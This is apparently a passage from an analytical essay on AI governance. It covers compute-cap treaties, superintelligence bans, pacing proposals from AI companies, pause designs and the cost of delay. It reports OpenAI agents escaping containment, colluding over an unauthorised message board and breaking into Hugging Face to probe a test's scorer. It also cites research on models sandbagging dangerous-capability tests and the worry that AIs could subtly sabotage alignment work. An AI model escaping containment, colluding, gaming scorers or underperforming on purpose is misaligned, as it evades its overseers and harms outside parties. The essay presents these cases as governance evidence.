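| Above $10^{27}$ | Banned | Banned |

In the monitored band, inspectors from both countries would have to approve each run in writing, and developers could use only techniques on an approved list. The coalition's technical body could allow exceptions, even above $10^{24}$ FLOP, for purposes it judged safe, such as medicine and self-driving cars. People could keep using existing AI services, which would run on chips that inspectors monitor.

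The draft treaty sets a tighter limit for models that already exist, $10^{23}$ FLOP of further training. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. A treaty can't recall those copies, but it can forbid large improvements to them. Because chips can do arithmetic at lower precision to save time, the draft requires developers to report either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number at a standard precision, whichever is higher.

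The two caps differ because Scher and colleagues want to stop before AI can automate AI research, whereas Aguirre leaves roughly human-level systems to courts and regulators. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict it before training, so they set their cap below both the scale at which they expect danger and the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of the time.

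They argue that a ban on further progress should not wait until a dangerous ability appears, because governments would then have to control how people run the dangerous model as well as how they train its successors. That would require far more intrusive monitoring, and there would be more chips to track down.

The treaty is meant to be temporary but has no end date. Conditions for lifting the restrictions might include years of success in alignment research, agreement that its methods would work on a superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. The drafters think meeting these conditions could take decades.

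### What a cap buys as algorithms improve

A FLOP cap limits an input, and developers keep learning to get more out of the same input. At roughly 40% of its rated speed, since chips lose much of that speed waiting for data, an H100, the Nvidia chip that the draft treaty uses as its unit, performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second. A thousand of them perform $4 \times 10^{17}$ operations a second, so they reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give for 16 H100s, the thousand chips would cost about \$31 million, which many companies could afford.

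Suppose that better algorithms divide the computation needed for a given result by $g$ every year. After $n$ years, a fixed cap $L_0$ buys as much capability as $L_0\,g^n$ bought at the start. To hold capability steady, the cap has to fall to

$$L_n = \frac{L_0}{g^n}.$$

With $g = 3$, the rate that Scher and colleagues use, the same cap allows 243 times as much after five years. To keep capability constant, the cap would have to fall from $10^{24}$ to about $4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, less than half the treaty's monitoring threshold. A single chip could perform that many operations in four months. With $g = 6$, the cap allows about 7,800 times as much, and a single chip could match the original month-long run in under four days.

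A falling cap therefore eventually reaches ordinary computers. Aguirre concedes that a compute limit would not be useful for very long if efficiency at the frontier improved as fast as it has in image recognition, where the computation needed for a given level of performance has fallen 2.5-fold a year. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to do so.

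The value of $g$ is very uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, is the source of the threefold figure. It analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models and estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That interval puts the yearly value of $g$ between about 1.8 and 5.3, so over five years the effective computation allowed under the cap could grow by a factor of between about 20 and 4,100. A sixfold rate lies just above the interval but is still possible, because the estimate is based on how well models predict text and excludes gains from training them further for particular tasks or letting them reason for longer.

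$g$ also appears to depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Hans Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the measured gain to the switch to the transformer architecture, which saves far more computation in large models than in small ones. It concludes that small models have improved much more slowly than people assumed. If this continues, ordinary computers will stay harmless for longer than the formula implies, and a low cap will stay effective for longer than a high one.

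Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. A government would have little warning of another such invention. A different approach to AI might need far less computation from the start.

For these reasons, Scher and colleagues want to hold $g$ close to 1 by restricting research. Their draft covers work that would make general-purpose systems much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across scattered computers, the design of more efficient AI chips, and better ways to manufacture those chips. Governments would monitor some of this work and forbid the rest, and nobody could fund, teach or publish forbidden work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay unrestricted as long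 as it did not advance general abilities.

They accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea. In practice, nobody may know which side of the line a project falls on until it is finished. The researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 tested it mainly on translation, which would have looked like research on an application. Under the draft, each country would set up a secure way to report and contain accidental discoveries, but by the time a discovery is reported, several people know the idea, and it may be simple enough to explain in conversation.

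### Banning superintelligence by name

A law could instead forbid superintelligence itself and leave numerical thresholds to be set later. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that ..." and "strong public buy-in".

The list of supporters is unusually broad. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. More than 70,000 people have signed, including 5,000 through a petition by the campaign group Ekō. In the organisers' own polling, 64% agreed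 and 5% favoured the status quo, according to *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*.

Keeping the text short helped bring such different people together, but it left the hard questions open. The text doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how large a majority counts as buy-in. Scientists would also have to agree that a superintelligence was safe before anyone had built one to test, so their evidence would have to come from theory and weaker systems. If weaker systems are a poor guide, the condition may never be met, which would make the prohibition permanent in practice.

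In June 2026, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued in *Persuasion* for an outright treaty ban.

1. Companies are trying to build autonomous systems that could overpower any state's security forces.
2. Nobody knows how to keep such systems under control, and research on control is falling behind research on capability.
3. Even if one company solved the problem, another could go ahead without using the solution.
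4. A single uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger every country, including the one that built it.
5. Governments should therefore forbid anyone to build one, at home and by treaty.

He thinks states can do this for now because a few firms dominate the chip supply chain and large data centres are visible from space. But as algorithms and chips improve, the resources needed could shrink until monitoring becomes impossible, so he wants governments to act soon.

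When the chief executives of several AI companies called for pacing, Miotti replied in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down would do nothing about the threat. That is too strong, because if research on control can succeed at all, extra time makes success before the deadline more likely. His conclusion would follow if control were impossible in principle, but the June article argues only that no solution is in sight. The third premise better supports a ban, or at least binding rules, because voluntary caution leaves the least cautious developer free to continue.

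Under his ban, a coalition of states would forbid superintelligence at home and deter everyone else from building it. The ban would not restrict AI for defence, science and industry, and it would not create a global regulator.

### The trouble with definitions

Legislators took up the idea in September 2026, and their drafts define superintelligence differently. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill in the US Congress that would ban it permanently, with up to 20 years in prison for some violations. The bill is unlikely to pass, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A court might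 decide that existing models already qualify, depending on which humans it compared them with. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* gives a narrower definition, under which a system must exceed human performance across most domains. The choice between "match" and "exceed" could decide whether the products of several of the world's largest companies are legal.

The other common approach defines superintelligence by what it could do to people. The American bill also covers systems able to disempower humanity. In the MIRI draft, a superintelligence is an AI that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted for the British parliament, describes a system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services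 and the police. These definitions describe the right danger, but nobody can safely test whether a system meets them.

Scher and colleagues deal with this in their draft through a legal presumption that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence, whatever their actual intent. In practice, whether someone is in violation then depends almost entirely on those limits, not on how superintelligence is defined.

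### Compute, capability or research

The ControlAI draft combines three kinds of threshold. The government would monitor large suppliers of compute. Developers would have to take precautions against material improvements in four listed skills: cyberattack, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. Automated AI research would be a crime in itself, punishable by up to life imprisonment. Four invented cases show why a drafter might want all three.

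| Case | Compute cap | Capability limit | Research ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| A huge model that only forecasts weather | Stops it unless exempt | Allows it | Allows it |
| A small model trained on virology data by known methods | Allows it | Stops it if testers find the skill | Allows it |
| An existing model with better tools and more time to reason | Allows it, unless running speed counts too | Stops it if someone tests it again | Depends on whether the method is new |
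| An algorithm that makes training ten times cheaper | Allows it | Allows it until someone uses it | Stops it if inspectors learn of it |

A capability threshold comes closest to targeting what people fear, and it doesn't go out of date when algorithms improve. But most testing happens after training, when the dangerous model already exists and someone could steal it. Tests also show only what testers manage to get a model to do. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), Teun van der Weij and colleagues prompted and trained models to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping their scores on general tests. A developer, or perhaps a sufficiently capable model, could therefore hide an ability that the law forbids.

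Capability limits also restrict more than they appear to. A model that gets better at programming usually gets better at finding flaws in other people's programs, which is most of what a cyberattack requires. The ControlAI draft would require regulators to address such transferable gains, and a court would presume a substantial risk of building superintelligence if a developer's work had materially improved a listed skill. The developer would be guilty only if it had also disregarded that risk. Even so, Miotti's assurance that other AI development could continue is hard to reconcile with a rule that affects almost any improvement to a general-purpose model.

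The ban on automated research might also cover work already under way. It applies where AI determines or materially influences a project's aims or methods and no person has approved them before each important stage. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research in August, but whether that work would be legal depends on whether a human supervisor approved each stage in advance or only reviewed the result.

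The British bill is unlikely to pass. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it as a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The government will not support it but is considering narrower measures on national security, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

### What a ban would cost, and whether it has a target

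*The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti in Persuasion, objected that a ban would give up protection as well as avoid danger. An AI that could design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against every such virus, and advanced AI might help with asteroids, climate change or famine. Aguirre answers this kind of objection by arguing that narrow or closely supervised tools could deliver most of these benefits, and the MIRI draft exempts medical work for the same reason. Neither Aguirre nor the draft shows how much would be lost under a ban. A specialised model may be enough to design a vaccine, but breadth matters for finding unexpected links between distant fields.

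How much people lose from a ban also depends on how long it lasts. Under the Statement's conditions, people might get the benefits of superintelligence late, while a permanent ban like the one Sanders and Casar propose would deny them those benefits unless a later legislature repealed it. Even a delay may be too long for someone whose illness is incurable today.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the debate starts from a mistake. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity, whose effects took decades to spread because factories had to reorganise around it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could have in vastly greater amounts than people. They think danger comes from power to change the world, and that a system that beats everyone on tests doesn't gain such power unless people give it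 access to things that matter. People can withhold or limit that access, and can audit and monitor how the system uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore reject bans meant to keep advanced AI from spreading, which they expect to concentrate power in a few companies, and prefer to make society more resilient.

Scher and colleagues answer such doubts by arguing that a ban doesn't require certainty. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents, drawn from leading AI conferences, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. They argue that no other industry would accept such odds. Narayanan and Kapoor have objected elsewhere that these percentages have no sound basis, because there is no record of similar events to calculate them from. The survey shows that many researchers take the possibility seriously, which is some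 reason for caution, but it can't show that 10% is about right.

Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in ordinary controls is easier to test. Miotti points to the summer of 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into another company's systems. The incident shows that a leading company can fail to withhold access even when it is trying to, though better security might have prevented it and it is not evidence of superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on companies and governments reliably withholding access from much more capable systems.

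A government can't enforce a ban on superintelligence by waiting for one to appear. It has to cap training, restrict what AI systems can do or ban research well below that level. Those rules would burden people even if superintelligence were impossible, whereas a law that forbade only superintelligence itself would then burden almost no one.

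## Slowing down, pausing and starting again

Most leaders of frontier AI companies reject a ceiling, but in 2026 several of them began asking for delay. A delay postpones a capability without ruling it out, so its supporters have to explain what people would do with the extra time and when the delay would end.

### The argument for delay

1. The risk of an advanced AI system doing great harm falls as people get better at aligning, monitoring and securing such systems.
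2. Getting better at this takes time, and more money or staff can replace only some of that time.
3. Capability is currently growing faster than safety work can keep up with.
4. If developers slowed down, they and their governments would use the time well.
5. The fall in risk would be worth more than the benefits that arrive late.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, relies heavily on the first premise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risk from AI depends on how carefully people build it, and so rejects the picture of AI as a throw of the dice with fixed odds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts careful work can make the risk very small but never argues for it.

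Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defended the second premise in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). He argued that developers can't simply fix faults as they appear, because a capable system with the wrong goals might hide them until it was too late. Methods will probably also change several times on the way to superintelligence, and each change may force researchers to stop and redo some of their work. Safety may also add time directly, for instance if a safer system takes longer to train. He thinks a few months would not be enough, and even a decade would probably be too short if only humans did the research. These are one forecaster's judgments, and nobody has a good way to measure how much work is left.

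The fourth premise is the easiest to doubt. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is $p_0$ today and safety work reduces it at a yearly rate $a$, so that after a delay of $T$ years it is

$$p(T) = p_0\,e^{-aT}.$$

If the starting risk is 20%, a five-year delay reduces it to about 12% with $a = 0.1$ and to under 2% with $a = 0.5$. The value of $a$ might be low if companies carried on as before during the delay, with safety work getting about 6% of their research compute, as at Anthropic in July.

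### From the 2023 letter to 2026

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to spend the time writing shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading laboratory paused.

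According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the letter missed most of the technical nuance and didn't explain where a pause was needed. Two months later, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year, in effect a form of pacing. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were calling for an international body able to slow frontier development when necessary.

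Amodei now also supports slowing down, but he still thinks the 2023 letter was wrong for its time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause "made little sense" then because nobody could say what to do with it. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believes an extra year or two of this research before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

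This argument is good for alignment experiments, which need a misbehaving model to study, but weaker for the other purposes a pause could have served. Governments could have started work in 2023 on secure data centres, legislation and ways to check whether a rival is keeping a promise, all without such a model. However, the letter could not make anyone do that work, and six months would not have been long enough to finish it.

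### The Hugging Face incident

Supporters of delay most often cite an incident that took place between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype. The agents escaped their isolated environment and reached the internet. Inc. Russia reports that they then used a chain of software flaws and stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

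METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated an attack by AI agents in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been unable to communicate had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how a test's scoring program worked, rather than at stealing the answers.

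The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gives no calculation for this, so it is best read as an expert's worry. Sceptics can reply that OpenAI had asked the agents to hack. It is harder to dismiss the fact that OpenAI took about a week after the attack ended to discover that its own agents were responsible, which supports the premise that oversight is falling behind capability.

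### What the companies and their staff proposed

In the same month, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed for a slowdown, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to create common knowledge. A developer who privately favours coordination has little reason to propose it without knowing that rivals favour it too.

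In September Amodei set out three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Altman agreed, adding that by "pace" he didn't mean "stop", as Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026) reported.

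On 30 November Amodei added five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier developers (Mynavi News, 2026; Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*).

- Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test and audit models, and regulators could block a model's release, training or internal use.
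- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable new model could not help to improve its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except through safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators could block models above certain capability thresholds if their safety had not improved to match.

Amodei prefers such thresholds to caps on compute, even though all capability limits share the problem of late testing. He does not propose values for the thresholds.

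The waiting period, the most original of the five, slows progress proportionally more as development gets faster. Suppose that developers need $\tau$ days to build each generation of models with the help of the one before, and that the law adds a wait of $w$ days. Each generation then takes $\tau + w$ days. If $\tau$ is 120, a 90-day wait makes progress about 43% slower. If AI automates the work and $\tau$ falls to 10, the same wait makes progress 90% slower. However small $\tau$ becomes, a 90-day wait allows only about four generations a year. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* compares the waiting period to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the chain reaction in check.

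The wait limits the number of steps but not their size, and older models can keep helping in the meantime. Four large steps a year could still mean very fast progress. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, called the proposed waits "too fast" and said nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

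Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal the same day. Constantin (2026) summarises its two principles in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. AI companies would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may be relative to people. These limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman justify the limits by arguing that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it far exceeded human understanding, as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

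OpenAI suggests perplexity as the main measure. If a model gives probability $p_i$ to the word that actually comes next at each of $N$ places in a text, its perplexity is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that always gives the right word a one-in-twenty chance has a perplexity of 20, and lower is better. Developers can compute perplexity easily and compare scores, provided they use the same text and count words in the same way. But it is an odd way to measure AI "relative to people". In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even small language models of the time beat people at predicting the next word, so AI passed the human score years ago without becoming superintelligent. Training that makes a model a better agent can also leave its perplexity unchanged or make it worse. OpenAI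 wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), and to base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin notes that the post doesn't say where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### What the companies did

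Both companies have also slowed some of their own work. The relevant stages of training are pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data, and reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

| When (2026) | Company | Measure | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Stopped reinforcement learning meant for products for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August | Security after the Hugging Face incident |
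| September | OpenAI | Paused training and testing of its most capable models | An agent had escaped a training environment |
| November | Anthropic | Moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks | Better alignment, and protection of the model against theft |
| November | Anthropic | Began a trial in which a new frontier model waits 14 days before it helps to improve later ones | First step towards a speed limit |

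OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company stopped work in August after something went wrong, and that the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reported Brockman as saying that the company halted a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive.

Anthropic says no incident prompted its delay. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, which suggests how it intends to use the time. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

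These delays are real, but short compared with the years Kokotajlo thinks necessary. Anthropic's 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require, and on its own it would allow up to 26 generations a year. The company presents its measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Smaller-scale research continues during the pretraining delay, so the next model may start from better methods and recover some of the lost time. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that both companies kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slowdown. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, points out that the November post itself calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

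### Plan A

In July 2026, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a plan for a much longer delay. In this scenario, which the group recommends but does not predict, the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The recommended course, Plan A, has four stages.

- **Agreement, around 2029.** The two governments locate nearly all AI chips and let each other see what happens in the data centres.
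- **Growth, to about 2035.** Companies keep training better models under a ceiling that both governments raise at the same time and by the same amount, until AI matches the best human experts.
- **Pause, 2035 to 2040.** Capability stays at that level while huge numbers of expert-level AIs work on alignment under guard.
- **Restart, around 2040.** Once people are confident that these systems are aligned, they give them a veto over acts such as launching nuclear weapons, and development continues towards superintelligence.

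Even during the slowdown, the scenario's economy grows by about 85% a year in the early 2030s, and only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. Governments limit growth to one doubling a year and pay everyone a dividend.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains why the plan would pause AI development at expert level. Systems at that level could do useful alignment research, and guards, monitoring and restricted connections could probably still contain them, but would not contain a superintelligence. The weakness is that people would be asking possibly misaligned systems how to align their successors. Under the plan, AIs from other companies and countries would check the work, and researchers would deliberately create misaligned systems to learn how they behave. If expert-level systems could sabotage research too subtly for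 either check to catch, the five-year pause would make people more confident without making AI safer.

The article also gives reasons not to wait fifty years. Arms agreements tend to break down within decades. A government might secretly keep some chips, and the article estimates that a hidden project could become decisive after somewhat more than a decade. As computing gets cheaper, more groups could train dangerous systems unnoticed. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could also happen during the wait.

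Plan A's dates are not fixed, because the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Semafor described the plan as a bit like a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed. Plan A puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo thinks the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15% even if it did.

### How a pause should end

A pause that ends too early is wasted, and one without a credible end may never attract signatures. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compares ways of ending one. He imagines a treaty among the NATO states and China that caps training compute, with a few weaker countries outside it. A "relaxation condition" is whatever has to happen before the parties raise the cap. He judges such conditions by four criteria:

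- accuracy, meaning whether the condition tracks the actual risk, even when companies are trying to satisfy it on paper
- verifiability, meaning whether everyone can tell that someone has met it
- sovereignty, meaning how much freedom it leaves each state
- precedent, meaning whether earlier treaties used it successfully.

He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. His ratings show why nobody has found an easy answer.

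| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

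Finke rates only progress in safety as highly accurate, but someone would have to define how much progress is enough. One candidate is a test in which paid attackers fail to make a model produce harmful output. In 3,000 hours of such testing on one system he describes, no attacker beat it on all ten test cases. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people beat all ten within five days. A treaty that had relied on the first result would have raised the cap too soon. An absence of incidents is easier to check, but anyone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident, and a lack of incidents under the cap is weak evidence of what would happen without it.

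Finke examined earlier treaties on nuclear, naval and biological weapons, missile defence, climate and the ozone layer, and none specifies what success would end the whole treaty. Instead, they mostly provide for a state that changes its mind and wants to leave. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited warships for about 14 years, after which any party could end it with two years' notice, and Japan did. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a clause that allowed withdrawal because of extraordinary events. North Korea used a similar clause to leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but many states still refuse to recognise its withdrawal.

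Finke proposes a different approach, based on the ozone agreements. In 1985 governments agreed to study the problem and cooperate, and two years later they agreed to binding cuts in the Montreal Protocol. Finke reverses this order because AI moves too fast to leave unrestricted while people study it. Restrictions would start at once and last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A state could also leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started to build one.

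Finke's proposal doesn't fit well with his own ranking. He puts accuracy first, but if the parties disagree, his treaty ends on a fixed date, an approach he rates low on accuracy. A government that wanted to resume could reject every proposed condition and wait. Under Plan A, by contrast, disagreement prolongs the pause. That is safer if every state stays in, but a state that sees no lawful way out may refuse to sign or may cheat. This is why Finke gives so much weight to sovereignty.

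### What delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, and some of them would live if advanced AI brought cures sooner. Nick Bostrom has twice worked out what this implies, each time from different moral assumptions.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom argued that each second of delay in settling the surrounding galaxies wastes energy that could have supported, on his most conservative estimate, a hundred trillion lives. He still concluded that utilitarians should put safety before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades loses a minute fraction of the total, while extinction loses all of it. By his calculation, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

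He noted even then that speed matters more if only existing people count, since they will die during a long delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he adopts that view for the sake of argument. He assumes that a safe superintelligence would cure disease and ageing, lowering everyone's death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds today and raising the average lifespan to about 1,400 years. Without it, the average living person has about 40 years left. If the chance of catastrophe is $p$, building superintelligence lengthens the average life whenever $(1-p) \times 1400 > 40$, which holds for any $p$ below about 97%. He compares this to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

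That result compares building superintelligence now with never building it. A simplified version of his timing problem asks how long to wait. Let $m$ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence, $L$ the average life after a successful launch, and $a$ the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Another year of waiting loses a fraction $m$ of the people who would have benefited, but also lowers the risk for those who remain. Expected years of life are greatest if people launch when the risk has fallen to

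$$p^* = \frac{m - 1/L}{m + a}.$$

With $m = 1/40$ and $L = 1400$, the best delays are as follows.

| Yearly fall in risk, $a$ | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 54% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | About 9 years | About 4 months |
| 50% | 5% | About 5 years | About 3 years |

The longest delays are best when the starting risk is high and safety work is moderately productive. If safety work achieves almost nothing, people die during the wait and little is gained, while if it is very productive, a few years are enough. Bostrom's fuller models also allow for a better quality of life after success, for people valuing distant years less, and for each extra year mattering less than the one before. Accepting a high risk is still often the best choice in these models. In many of them, the best course is to reach the necessary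 capability quickly and pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers can study the actual system. This resembles Amodei's objection to pausing in 2023. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

The results depend heavily on whether future people count morally. If they do, the yearly loss from delay falls from one part in 40 to roughly one in a billion, based on the figures in *Astronomical Waste*. With a starting risk of 50% and $a = 10\%$, the optimal wait under the formula is then nearly two centuries, ignoring the chance that something else destroys civilisation first. Averages also obscure differences in people's interests, because a sick 80-year-old gains from an early launch while a healthy child has more reason to wait. And most people have not agreed to this gamble, unlike a patient who consents to surgery.

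Plan A's supporters also reply that a pause at expert level would not hold back most of the cures. If expert-level AI halved the death rate during the pause, the nine-year wait in the table would grow to nearly 16 years.

### Stockpiles, rivals and incumbents

A pause can also make the restart more dangerous. If companies may not train bigger models but keep buying chips, they could train increasingly capable models once the limit is lifted. Suppose that each year the stock of chips doubles and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third. After five years, a developer could train with the equivalent of about 7,800 times as much computation. Lifting the limit overnight would allow five years of progress in one jump, with no intermediate models to learn from. Kokotajlo estimates that if a deal collapsed, the race would resume with 10 to 100 times as much computation.

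Raising the limit in steps, as Finke and Plan A both propose, deals with an orderly restart. It doesn't help if the agreement breaks down, because nobody would then be enforcing the steps. If that happens, Kokotajlo wants countries to destroy the data centres they built after the deal, so that everyone returns roughly to where they began. A government that had just left the agreement in order to race would have a strong reason to refuse, so other countries would need some way to force it to comply.

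Amodei calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", mainly because he fears that authoritarian states would keep going and build advanced AI first. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If American companies released two generations a year and waited 60 to 90 days after each, they would lose at most four to six months a year, which would soon use up that lead if Chinese developers kept their pace. But Kokotajlo argues that Chinese progress draws largely on American progress, so slowing one also slows the other. Amodei wants to protect the lead with export controls on chips, though this may make China less willing to coordinate. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that the American and Chinese governments both rejected the September proposal.

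Mowshowitz asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. If so, Amodei's objection to a pause is about feasibility, and better verification could answer it. If not, he must think either that the benefits are worth the risk or that the risk is already manageable, and Mowshowitz would like him to argue for that.

Critics also suspect that the companies calling for delay would profit from it. Rich companies can bear heavy rules more easily than newcomers can, and an agreement among leading companies to slow down can look like a cartel. Altman has acknowledged both dangers. Some readers took Amodei's September essay for marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market debut in November. But his proposed rules would exempt smaller developers, and a pause at the frontier would give those behind a chance to catch up, so incumbents would not obviously gain. Alek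 Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project worry instead that case-by-case approval might let companies carry on as before with official endorsement, since regulators can't yet reliably tell which models are dangerous.

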